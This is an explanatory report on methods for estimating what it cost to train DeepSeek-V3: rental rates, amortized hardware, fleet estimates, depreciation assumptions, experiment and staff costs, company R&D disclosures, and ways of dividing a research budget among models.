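GPU rents in China, where DeepSeek is based, have at times been lower than in the United States despite US export controls. In 2024 the Financial Times found that a server with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost about $6 an hour to rent in China and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. In spring 2025, TechSpot reported that an eight-GPU H100 server in China rented for 75,000 yuan a month, down from highs of around 180,000. The rent per GPU hour thus fell from about $4.30 to $1.77.

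Chinese rental prices come closer to the rent DeepSeek gave up by using its own chips, while American prices are better for comparing V3 with American models. Either way, the prices have to cover the same items. The Shanghai Metals Market defines its standard Chinese H100 rent to include electricity and 13 percent value-added tax but not hosting or maintenance. If DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU hour included that tax, V3 would cost $4.9 million without it.

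### Finding a stand-in for the H800

Nvidia made the H800 for China, so an American rental price has to come from another chip, most naturally the H100. The H100 has faster links, which probably make it worth slightly more per hour and might have shortened V3's run. Multiplying H800 hours by H100 prices may therefore overstate the cost a little.

Pricing V3's GPU hours at an A100 price would seriously understate the cost. The Chinese price of 75 cents per A100 hour would put V3 at $2.1 million, but an A100 has less than a third of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and doesn't support the 8-bit format DeepSeek used, so the run would have taken at least three times as many hours on A100s. Averages over several chips have a similar problem. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a median on-demand price of $1.35 an hour in October 2024 and $1.60 in November 2026 for a group that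 includes H100s, A100s and other chips. The October 2024 price would put V3 at $3.8 million, but one-year H100 contracts in the middle half of the market all cost more than $1.35 an hour.

### The date of the price

When a customer reserves GPUs, the price at signing applies to the whole run. On-demand customers pay the going rate as they use the machines, so their cost should be calculated with an average price weighted by the hours used in each period. Cottier and colleagues instead matched prices to each model's publication date, which outsiders can find more easily.

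The choice of rental rate makes a modest difference for V3. One-year contracts cost $2.15 to $2.45 per GPU hour in the third quarter of 2024, which would put the run at about $6.4 million instead of $5.6 million. The choice would have mattered more in early 2026, when signing in March instead of January would have added about $1.6 million for the same hours.

### Comparing models at one price

A rental price is most useful for comparing developers. At $2 per GPU hour, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $61.7 million, while training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million. Any other price applied to both models gives the same ratio. Outsiders can check the calculation without seeing either company's books, and some statutes require the use of cloud prices to determine whether costs meet their thresholds.

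The comparison is misleading if it uses different prices or different kinds of hours for the two models. Patel and Nishball give $29.1 million for pre-training the same Llama model and compare that with about $5 million for DeepSeek. Their Llama figure appears to use the $1.42 cost per GPU hour without a margin, and it assumes the speed of a benchmark on Nvidia's own cluster, which implies about a third fewer hours than Meta reported. DeepSeek's figure uses its reported hours and a $2 rent. This makes V3's advantage look about half as large as it is when both models' reported hours are priced at the same rate.

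Rental prices are a poorer guide to what any one developer spent. Large developers mostly own their chips or have private agreements, and Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud prices were on average about twice the amortized cost of hardware and energy. Market swings can also change the estimated cost of the same run. V3's GPU hours come to $12.0 million at the highest Chinese rent TechSpot reported, but $4.9 million at the 2025 rent, which had fallen because China had built more data centers than it could fill. A developer could therefore look more than twice as efficient just by training during a glut. Comparisons across years should use one fixed price for every model, or compare GPU hours on the same type of chip.

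## Charging a run for a cluster the developer owns

A developer that owns its GPUs pays no rent, but each training run uses up part of the useful life of the machines it bought. The amortized cluster cost charges the run for that use. Estimating it requires the purchase price, a rule for spreading that price over time, and the cost of keeping the machines running. At 2024 and 2025 chip prices, reasonable choices for these inputs put V3's cost between about $2.7 million and about $10 million.

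### The value a run uses up

Cottier and colleagues charge a run for the value its chips lose while it lasts. They set no fixed lifespan. They assume that a chip keeps 72 percent of its value from one year to the next, because newer chips do the same work for less money. Their rate is the long-run improvement in how much arithmetic a dollar of GPU buys, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, and 10^(−0.14) is 0.72. The calculation has three parts:

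start value per GPU = purchase cost per GPU × 0.72^(age in years when training starts)

hardware cost ≈ start value per GPU × (GPU hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

energy cost = GPU hours × average power per GPU in kilowatts × electricity price per kilowatt-hour

8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10, the yearly rate at which a chip is losing value when training starts. The second line treats this rate of loss as constant, which is close enough for runs of a few months. The purchase cost must include the server and the network as well as the chip. If Cottier and colleagues know only the chip's price, they multiply it by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network.

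Suppose DeepSeek paid $31,250 per GPU, the all-in H100 figure that follows from Patel and Nishball's server cost, and the chips were a year old when V3's training began:

1. The start value is $31,250 × 0.72, or about $22,600 per GPU.
2. V3's 2.788 million GPU hours equal 318 GPUs running for a year.
3. $22,600 × 318 × 0.32 gives about $2.3 million for hardware.
4. Electricity at 14 cents per GPU hour adds $0.4 million.

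The total is $2.7 million, or 97 cents per GPU hour. With new chips it would be $3.6 million. Both figures are probably a little low, because H100 servers cost more in 2023 than they did when Patel and Nishball priced them.

### Why it comes out at half the cloud price

DeepSeek's rental figure for V3 is about twice the $2.7 million, in line with the average ratio that Cottier and colleagues found. Their cloud prices already included the discount for a three-year commitment. They recommend the amortized method wherever the data allow it, because it reflects the lower costs of large developers and shows how much of the total is chips, servers, network and energy. They found that training costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 by the amortized method and 2.5 times by cloud prices, so the choice hardly matters for tracking growth.

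An owner saves only part of the $1.03 difference between 97 cents and DeepSeek's $2 per GPU hour. Cottier and colleagues leave out the data center building, its staff and maintenance, and the interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware, all of which a cloud provider has to recover in its rent. Patel and Nishball's ownership cost of $1.42 per GPU hour includes these expenses and leaves out only the rental margin, so about 45 cents of the difference pays for things an owner needs too.

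Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against actual costs for only two models, and the amortized method came closer for one while cloud prices came closer for the other. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, they inferred an actual cost of about $1.2 million, compared with $0.8 to $0.9 million from the amortized method and $2 million from cloud prices. Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to its training log, compared with $0.7 million from the amortized method and $1.5 million from cloud prices. Cottier and colleagues consider their amortized estimates for GPU-trained models accurate to within a factor of three or four, a margin wide enough to cover the whole disputed difference between the cost of owning and renting.

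The assumed depreciation rate has a fairly small effect on the cost estimates. Lowering it from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year reduced the estimates by 15 percent on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10 percent. With a faster rate, a run uses up a larger share of a chip's value, but the chip is also worth less when the run begins.

A cluster's purchase price is far higher than the amortized cost of one run. Cottier and colleagues estimate GPT-4's amortized cost at $40 million and the purchase price of its hardware at $800 million. V3's 2,048 GPUs would have cost $64 million at $31,250 each. The best-known estimate for DeepSeek is also a purchase cost, but it covers a much larger set of machines.

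### SemiAnalysis's estimate of the fleet

In January 2025, Patel and colleagues put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Some early reports gave $1.3 billion for the servers. The $1.6 billion corresponds to the roughly 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs they believed the company had access to. heise online breaks these down into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, which are weaker chips that Nvidia made for China after the H800 ban. It adds 10,000 older A100s, which High-Flyer had bought before the export controls, and applies the $1.6 billion to all 60,000 GPUs.

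Patel and colleagues present their figures as beliefs and offer no invoices or customs records. They refer readers to their own model of the chip market, which they sell, and credit the researcher Lennart Heim alongside their own data. They are "confident" only that DeepSeek spent well above $500 million on hardware over the company's history. That threshold is less than a third of the figure that made headlines. They also write that DeepSeek had H20s on order, so some of the fleet may have arrived too late to train V3.

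DeepSeek did not confirm the estimate and did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to NBC New York. Patel and colleagues reject Alexandr Wang's claim of 50,000 H100s, because their own count of 50,000 includes the weaker versions made for the Chinese market. heise online suspects that Wang confused the H100 with the Hopper family. The 10,000 H100s are the least certain part of Patel and colleagues' count, since nobody involved in a banned purchase had a reason to keep a public record.

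### What period the $944 million covers

The text of the SemiAnalysis report gives no period for the operating cost. The Monexus (2026), an online outlet, presents it as an annual sum, mostly research salaries and failed experiments, but simple arithmetic contradicts both claims.

If the $944 million covered one year of running 60,000 GPUs, it would come to $1.80 per GPU hour. That is too high for power and hosting alone, because Patel and Nishball, writing for the same firm seven months later, put the full cost of owning an H100, including its purchase, at $1.42 per hour. Over four years, the rate would be 45 cents, or 54 cents for a fleet of 50,000. Patel and Nishball's figure leaves 53 cents after the purchase price, so four years fits well. It is still an inference, and three or five years would not be unreasonable.

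Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees and mentioned alleged offers of over $1.3 million for promising candidates. Even if every employee had earned $1.3 million, the payroll would have been $195 million a year, a fifth of the supposed annual bill. According to heise online, the estimate excludes the development teams' salaries. This fits SemiAnalysis's usual practice of leaving research pay out of ownership costs.

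### From the fleet to one run

A fleet of 50,000 GPUs supplies 438 million GPU hours a year. Training V3 used 2.788 million of them, about 0.6 percent of a year's supply, and DeepSeek still had the GPUs when the run ended. Charging the full $1.6 billion hardware cost to V3 would mean charging none of it to R1 or any later job.

The fair comparison divides the fleet's cost by the GPU hours it can supply. Servers and operations come to $2.54 billion. Over four years, 50,000 GPUs in constant use supply 1.75 billion GPU hours, at about $1.45 each. At that rate, V3 costs $4.0 million. With heise online's count of 60,000 GPUs, an hour costs $1.21 and V3 costs $3.4 million. These rates are averages over a mixed fleet, and an hour on an H800 should cost more than an hour on an old A100. But pricing V3's own cluster at Patel and Nishball's $1.42 per GPU hour also gives $4.0 million. That agreement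 is reassuring, though both numbers come from SemiAnalysis.

The $4.0 million figure assumes that no GPU is ever idle and that the fleet lasts exactly four years. The table varies both assumptions for a fleet of 50,000 GPUs, with $1.6 billion in servers and running costs of $236 million a year regardless of use.

| Useful life | V3 if GPUs are always in use | In use 80% of the time | In use 50% of the time |
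|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.9 million | $6.1 million | $9.8 million |
| 4 years | $4.0 million | $5.1 million | $8.1 million |
| 6 years | $3.2 million | $4.0 million | $6.4 million |

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is near the middle of the range. If the fleet lasts four years and its GPUs are busy 73 percent of the time, a GPU hour costs $2, the rate DeepSeek assumed. SemiAnalysis's billion-dollar figure for the fleet therefore makes DeepSeek's figure for the run look reasonable, and both can be right. V3's final run alone would have cost a billion dollars only if each GPU hour had cost about $359.

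### Three years or six

In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry and Nvidia publicly disagreed about how long a GPU stays useful, in a dispute unrelated to DeepSeek. Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by writing off their chips too slowly. Nvidia releases a new generation every two or three years, and he thought an old chip was not worth much after that. According to the National Law Review, he estimated that realistic schedules would cut the companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years. Nvidia replied that its customers write chips off over four to six years because the chips stay in service that long.

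The companies also disagreed with each other about how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened the life it assumes for its servers to 5.5 years. Meta's change cut its depreciation on the same machines by $2.92 billion that year, as Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, reports from the company's annual filing.

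The evidence on physical wear favors the longer lives. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* reports an anonymous Google engineer's claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years, but also a named Google executive's statement that the company's own AI chips are still fully in use after seven or eight. Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) has better data. Google's cloud retired its last P100s nine years after that chip's launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. At an American supercomputing center, technicians replaced 0.36 percent of the A100s and 0.82 percent of the H100s per year. The H100 rate covers only 146 days and works out to two broken cards, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Even so, it is far below the 9 percent a year often quoted from Meta's Llama 3 training run, which Zeoli traces to a count of interrupted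 jobs rather than dead chips.

Burry's argument, though, is about a chip's value, and a chip that works perfectly can still be worthless. So far the market has not supported his argument. Patel and Nishball date the mass deployment of Hopper chips to about May 2023, so a three-year schedule would have written off the earliest of them by mid-2026. Their rent was rising that summer, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, claims that its older chips hold 95 percent of their value, Duprey reports in *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (2026). CoreWeave needs investors to believe that, and one period of shortage does not prove that chips will hold their value through a glut. But three years now looks too short for an H100-class chip.

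The assumed lifetime of the equipment greatly affects a company's annual accounts. Epoch AI estimates that a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. For V3, the longer lifetime lowers the cost from $4.9 million to $3.2 million at full use.

The cost of a run depends on how quickly the chips lose value each year, as well as on how long they last. Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most of its money early, which would justify charging early runs more. Writing a chip off evenly over four years charges 25 percent of its price to each year. At the rate from Cottier and colleagues, the charge is 28 percent in the first year, 20 in the second and about 10 in the fourth, and the chip still has more than a quarter of its original value after four years. Two identical runs on the same cluster,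 three years apart, would then have very different hardware costs.

### Interest on the money tied up

An owner also gives up whatever else the purchase money could have earned. Epoch AI includes this by converting the price into equal yearly payments, as a bank does with a mortgage:

yearly charge = purchase price × d ÷ (1 − (1 + d)^(−n))

Here d is the yearly return that investors require and n is the life in years. At 10 percent over four years, the yearly charge is 31.5 percent of the price instead of 25. On a $31,250 GPU, that adds about 23 cents an hour, or roughly $650,000 for V3. Adding this to the $1.42 from Patel and Nishball would count the cost of capital twice, because SemiAnalysis already includes it in the cost of ownership. The $944 million may include it too, but the published text doesn't make this clear.

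### Who pays for idle chips

Going from full use to half use doubles V3's cost in the table, a larger increase than going from six years to three. The assumption about use also has the least evidence behind it, because nobody outside the two companies knows how busy the shared fleet was. Patel and colleagues mention job advertisements in which DeepSeek promised recruits tens of thousands of GPUs without usage limits. This suggests some spare capacity, but job advertisements are weak evidence of how much the GPUs were used.

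Cottier and colleagues add nothing for idle time. Chips lose value even when idle, so their method leaves the value lost between jobs out of every model's cost. If a developer costed all its work this way, the total would be less than it had spent. Spreading idle hours evenly over all jobs fixes that, but then V3's calculated cost rises whenever High-Flyer's traders use fewer chips.

Neither result is satisfying, and the better rule probably depends on why the chips were idle. A normal amount of slack is part of the cost of having a fleet, so every job should bear a share. Idle capacity that a company bought for projects it later dropped is a loss on those projects. If a developer buys a cluster for a single model and has no other work for it, that model should bear the whole cost. Suppose DeepSeek had bought its 2,048 GPUs new for $64 million, trained V3, left them idle for the rest of the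 year and then sold them for 72 percent of what it paid. Under this rule, V3 would have cost about $18 million, not counting power.

### What the chips cost, or what they are worth

The calculations so far start from a purchase price. An owner can value a chip at its historical cost, which is what the company paid, at its replacement cost, which is what the same capacity would cost today, or at its resale value, which is what a buyer would pay for the used chip. In a calm market the three move together, so the choice among them hardly matters.

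The different ways of charging for an owned cluster produced very different figures in 2026. In July, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* put the cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 an hour for a large cloud company, which would make V3 a $3.3 million run. Rents were between $2 and $3 an hour and rising, so a renter would have paid roughly twice as much. Feeley reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in October that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. A developer that charged a run in that period for the actual change in resale value would therefore have recorded a negative hardware cost, at a time when renters were struggling to find hardware.

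A crash in GPU prices would have the opposite effect. GPUs are so expensive that the purchase price makes up most of the cost of owning them. For ordinary servers, SemiAnalysis found monthly costs of $220 for hosting and $301 for capital, so a fall in price would save their owner much less. Suppose the price of V3's GPUs fell by 80 percent, to $6,250 each, and a newcomer bought 2,048 of them from a bankrupt cloud company. Spread over four years, the purchase would cost 18 cents per GPU-hour instead of 89. If the other 53 cents stayed the same, the newcomer could train V3 for $2.0 million. The actual cost would be even lower, because the 53 cents includes the cost of capital, which would fall with the purchase price.

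A company that had bought the same chips before the crash would still show $4.0 million in its books for training the same model in the same number of hours, unless it had written down the chips' value. That figure is right for reporting what the company spent. When deciding whether to start another run, though, the company should use what the chips would sell for now, because it can't recover the rest of the money whether it trains or not.

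## Adding experiments, failed runs, staff and data

Rental and amortized figures both cover only the final run. The full development cost also includes the work that made the run possible, which DeepSeek left out of its $5.576 million figure for V3. Estimates of V3's computing cost based on outside methods, including experiments, range from about $7 million to about $58 million. These estimates exclude salaries and data.

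### What comes before the final run

Much of the preparation, including many ablations, happens on small models. In a scaling test, a lab trains increasingly large models and uses the trend to predict how a much larger one will perform. Lambert explained in Interconnects that labs do this to avoid spending time on full-size tests of ideas that fail. He described thousands of runs with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, some using up to a trillion tokens, and was sure that DeepSeek had worked this way.

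The number of runs is a poor guide to their cost. At V3's speed per GPU and $2 an hour, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens costs about $200, while training one with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens costs about $68,000. A thousand runs could therefore cost about $200,000 at the smaller size or $68 million at the larger.

Post-training also takes many attempts. Lambert's team at Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the recipe for its Tülu 3 model, and a table like DeepSeek's would include the cost of only one of them. By DeepSeek's count, V3's post-training cost $10,000. A thousand attempts of that size would cost $10 million, almost twice the cost of V3's pre-training, although most trial runs are probably smaller than the final one.

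Some training runs fail at full size. Abandoning a run of V3 halfway through would have added about $2.8 million to DeepSeek's costs. The company's engineers described a single full run, so V3 may not have had this cost. Developers also pay to evaluate their models, license and label data, and employ staff. DeepSeek's cost table has no line for data or staff.

The cost of earlier models is the hardest to separate from V3's. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention for V2 and used it again in V3. V2 was itself a product, but its final run also showed that the technique worked in a large model. Part of V2's training cost could therefore count as spending on experiments for V3.

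### Estimating experiments and staff from outside

Cottier and colleagues tried to estimate the full development cost of four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They had already used two other methods, one based on amortized hardware and the other on cloud prices. This third method estimates computing and staff costs in separate steps.

For computing, they multiply the final run by a factor that covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They put the factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, based on a few cases:

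- The smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in its paper add 14 percent to the main run. The true factor must be higher than 1.14, because this leaves out failures and other experiments.
- The developers of BLOOM spent about 63 percent of their computing on smaller models, which implies a factor of 2.7.
- Meta's OPT-175B team put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- Across Meta's AI infrastructure, one published estimate has one part experimentation to two parts training, or a factor of 1.5. "Training" there already includes some retraining and tuning of settings.

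None of the cases reaches 4, the upper end of Cottier and colleagues' range. They chose that figure because a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before the final run.

For staff, they multiply four quantities:

staff cost = number of contributors × share of working time × yearly pay × years of development

They took the number of contributors from each model's paper. For three of the models, they assumed that a contributor spent between 5 and 80 percent of full-time hours on the project, with a median of 20 percent. Gemini Ultra's paper lists contributors by role, so they set a different percentage for each role. They took salaries from two websites that collect salary data. Including equity (company shares), taxes and benefits, pay ranged from $210,000 to $690,000 a year, with a median of $330,000. They counted researchers, engineers and managers but left out operations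 and data-center staff.

By this method, staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, computing hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. Without equity, the staff share falls to between 19 and 33 percent. How equity is counted matters most for young companies, whose shares are hard to value when granted. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, which Cottier and colleagues considered unusual. Google's own chips cost it less than purchased ones would, and the Gemini paper listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

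The estimated cost of GPT-4 depends heavily on what is counted. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final run cost $40 million and the hardware for all of development cost $90 million. If hardware was 47 to 64 percent of the total, GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop. Altman's "more than $100 million" fits that range much better than $40 million, so he may have been referring to development cost.

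Cottier and colleagues call this their most comprehensive method, but they do not recommend it as the default until there is more data and better evidence on how companies develop models. It also takes more work than the other two methods and requires a list of contributors. It still leaves out the cost of acquiring data, which they say could be significant.

The factor of 2.2 puts V3's computing cost at $12.3 million, and the range from 1.2 to 4 gives $6.7 million to $22.3 million. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper. Under the median assumptions, a year of their work costs $9.2 million, which brings the total to about $21 million. The staff cost ranges from $1.5 million, with low estimates for both working time and pay, to $77 million, with high estimates for both. Both assumptions are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, but the staff cost is still far less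 certain than the GPU hours, and American salaries may be the wrong ones to use for Hangzhou.

### Lambert's two estimates for DeepSeek

Lambert made one estimate for V3 and another for the whole company. He thought the computing for V3's pre-training experiments was likely two to four times the amount DeepSeek reported. At $2 per GPU hour, that is $11 million to $22 million. His wording doesn't make clear whether this includes the final run. If not, the total is $17 million to $28 million. He based the multiple on what he knew of common practice at AI labs and gave no calculation. His range overlaps with the upper half of Cottier and colleagues' range, but they relied on a handful of older models, so neither estimate is much of a check on the other.

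He put DeepSeek's yearly spending closer to $500 million, or more than $1 billion if the company had operated in the United States. Most of that is computing, at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He estimated over $10 million a year each for staff and for electricity to run a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. The staff figure is low, since it comes to about $72,000 for each of the 139 authors.

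The weakest step is the estimate of the hardware's cost. Lambert thought the GPUs had probably cost over $1 billion, at $30,000 for an H100. That would buy about 33,000 H100s. But he cited counts of 20,000 to 50,000 GPUs in A100 equivalents, and an A100 has less than a third of an H100's speed. On those counts, DeepSeek had the computing power of at most about 16,000 H100s, which would have cost less than $500 million.

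SemiAnalysis's later estimate of about 50,000 Hopper GPUs supports him better. Its figures for server and operating costs, spread over four years, come to about $635 million a year. Those GPUs also served High-Flyer's traders and DeepSeek's users, so developing models must have cost less.

V3's final run would be about 1 percent of a $500 million budget, but that budget also paid for DeepSeek's other models and for answering users' queries.

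### How OpenAI's computing budget divided in 2024

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating training data.

The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research computing in 2024. If it had assumed three, research computing would have come to $3 billion, and the final runs' share of the total would have fallen from about 10 percent to about 8.

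The cost of the final runs is also an estimate, and most of it comes from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour per GPU. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million, the low ends give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. The 10 percent share is therefore imprecise, but the estimate would have to be far too low for the final runs to make up most of a $5 billion budget.

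The estimate is also getting old. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Nobody outside the company knows whether final runs still take up the same share of its computing budget.

### What Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed

Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with the models the companies had released. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D computing in the year to September 2025, and 12.3 percent of the $216 million Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025.

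The totals are the companies' own figures, but the shares are estimates. Denain and Wu calculated the FLOP used to train each released model, assumed that its chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of their peak rate in pre-training, and priced the resulting chip-hours at $1.50 to $3 each. Their estimates for reinforcement learning are even less certain. They give its utilization as 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, and the lower range would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive.

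MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a plausible range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, which is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the research on Hailuo from the company's total. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its total covers only rented computing and leaves out research on its own machines.

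These ratios measure money rather than computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because the chips sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

If V3's final run made up the same share of its development computing as at these companies, that computing cost $25 million using MiniMax's share, $45 million using Z.ai's and $58 million using OpenAI's. All three are above $22 million, the estimate from Cottier and colleagues' highest factor. Cottier and colleagues tried to count only the experiments behind one model, whereas a company's yearly total also includes spending on models it never releases and on research that only later models will use.

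### What Anthropic's accounts add

Denain and Wu hoped that more companies would disclose their research spending when they went public. Anthropic, one of the companies they named, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware also subtracted the cost of free access to Anthropic's Claude models, which was at most $640 million, and concluded that at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

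That still does not give the cost of a single model. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. It also groups training and research costs with internal use, which includes employees running Claude for their daily work. Epoch AI calculated the share that went to final runs at OpenAI, but an outsider cannot do the same for Anthropic from these disclosures.

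One company can also pay different prices for computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. If the company charged each model for the chips it ran on, a model trained on short-term capacity would look more expensive than an identical one trained on long-term capacity. Charging every model the quarter's average price would avoid this difference.

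Other costs in the accounts have nothing to do with developing models. The third quarter included $2.0 billion for a program that matches donations. Of the first half's $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes and similar instruments, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. Investors can exchange the notes for shares, so the notes' value rose with Anthropic's, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

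The annual figures are more reliable than those for part of a year, because US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but not of the part-year accounts. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, which implies costs of $12.65 billion across the whole business.

OpenAI has filed for its IPO only confidentially and is expected to list in 2027 at the earliest, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Its audited statement for 2025 leaked to the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The statement shows total company costs of $34 billion.

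| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all costs, 2025 | $34 billion | Audited statement, leaked |
| Anthropic, all operating costs, 2025 | $12.65 billion | Sum of two figures from annual accounts |
| Anthropic, computing, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Company's accounts for part of a year |
| Z.ai, R&D computing, year to June 2025 | $216 million | Listing documents, audit status unclear |
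| MiniMax, R&D computing, year to September 2025 | $141 million | Listing documents, audit status unclear |
| Anthropic, training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| OpenAI, R&D computing, 2024 | $5 billion | Estimate by Epoch AI from press reports |
| Final runs as a share of R&D computing | 10 to 23 percent | Estimates by Denain and Wu |

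Auditors have checked the broadest totals, but the figures closest to the cost of a model are outside estimates. Even complete audited accounts might not help much, because companies generally record research spending by year rather than by model, so someone would still have to divide it among the models.

### Dividing one research budget among three models

Suppose a developer spends $120 million in a year on research that serves a large text model, a video model and a small text model. The budget covers experiments, staff and data but not the final runs, which the developer prices at $2 per GPU hour. All the inputs are illustrative. The last three rows give each model's full development cost, which is the cost of its final run plus its share of the research budget.

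| | Large text model | Video model | Small text model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours of the final run | 3.0 million | 1.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Final-run rental cost | $6 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Yearly revenue | $40 million | $50 million | $110 million |
| Full cost, research divided by GPU hours | $78 million | $39 million | $13 million |
| Full cost, research divided equally | $46 million | $43 million | $41 million |
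| Full cost, research divided by revenue | $30 million | $33 million | $67 million |

The small model used a tenth of the GPU hours, so under the first rule its share of the research cost is $12 million, on top of its $1 million run. It earned 55 percent of the revenue, so under the third rule its share is $66 million. Its full cost rises from $13 million to $67 million, while the large model goes from the most expensive of the three to the cheapest. The developer's work and spending are the same under each rule, and every row adds up to $130 million.

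Dividing research spending in proportion to GPU hours makes sense if bigger models need more experiments. But when research makes one model more efficient, this rule shifts some of the spending to the others. If the research had halved the large model's GPU hours, that model's share of the research budget would have fallen from $72 million to about $51 million, with the difference added to the other two models. The small model's cost would have risen by $5 million, even though the large model got the benefit. The rule would also reduce V3's share, because much of DeepSeek's research went into reducing V3's GPU hours. The estimate of $25 million to $58 million for V3, calculated from company-wide ratios, relies on this rule because it assumes that research spending is proportional to the final run.

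The result of an equal division depends on what counts as a model. If the developer released the large model in two versions and counted them separately, each of the four models would be assigned $30 million of research costs instead of $40 million. That decision about product names would lower the small model's cost from $41 million to $31 million.

Dividing research costs among models by revenue reflects which ones succeeded commercially, but the developer learns a model's revenue only after release, and it changes every year. This method would assign almost none of the cost to a model that fails in the market, regardless of how much research went into it. DeepSeek lets anyone download V3 for free, so revenue would be a poor measure of how much research V3 used.

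The two rules sometimes give closer results. MiniMax's Hailuo video models brought in 32.7 percent of its revenue in 2025, and Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02 used about 40 percent of the computing for the company's final training runs, so either rule would assign video a similar share of the research cost. The compute share is uncertain, though, because their estimate for Hailuo 02 has a tenfold range.

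The example also assumes that the year's research served only that year's models. If half of it went into techniques for the next generation, the developer could charge $60 million to later models. The small model's cost would then be $7 million if the remaining research cost is allocated by GPU hours, and $34 million if it is allocated by revenue.

### Whether one model should bear the research

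The argument for counting full development cost is that the final run depends on earlier work. A company building a comparable model from scratch must also pay for experiments and people who can interpret them, so it will run out of money early if it budgets only for the final run. Full cost also shows more fairly how much a lab's success depended on earlier spending, which Baker complained the $6 million price tag left out.

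Critics object that including the full cost of research in V3's total charges one model for knowledge that many models use. DeepSeek reused its attention technique in R1 without having to invent it again, whereas a GPU hour used to train V3 can't be used for another model. Charging V3 for the whole invention overstates how much V3 added to DeepSeek's spending, but leaving the invention out ignores what DeepSeek paid to develop it.

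Outsiders also have little way to check the result, because they can't tell from a finished model how many experiments came before it. A developer could assign the cost of failed work to general research to look efficient, or to its best model to look formidable. Full cost rises with waste, too. If two labs produce the same model but one needs twice as many experiments, its model costs more to develop without being any better.

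The better measure depends on the question. If the question is what a company needs to spend to compete, it makes sense to use the whole research budget for a year or a generation of models, without splitting it between models. If the question is what one model added, the developer can count the spending it would have avoided by not making that model. For V3, this includes the final run, any experiments that only V3 needed, and the working time of the people assigned to it. It excludes the work on V2's attention technique, which DeepSeek would have paid for anyway. DeepSeek could calculate this figure with fairly little guesswork, but an outsider could not.

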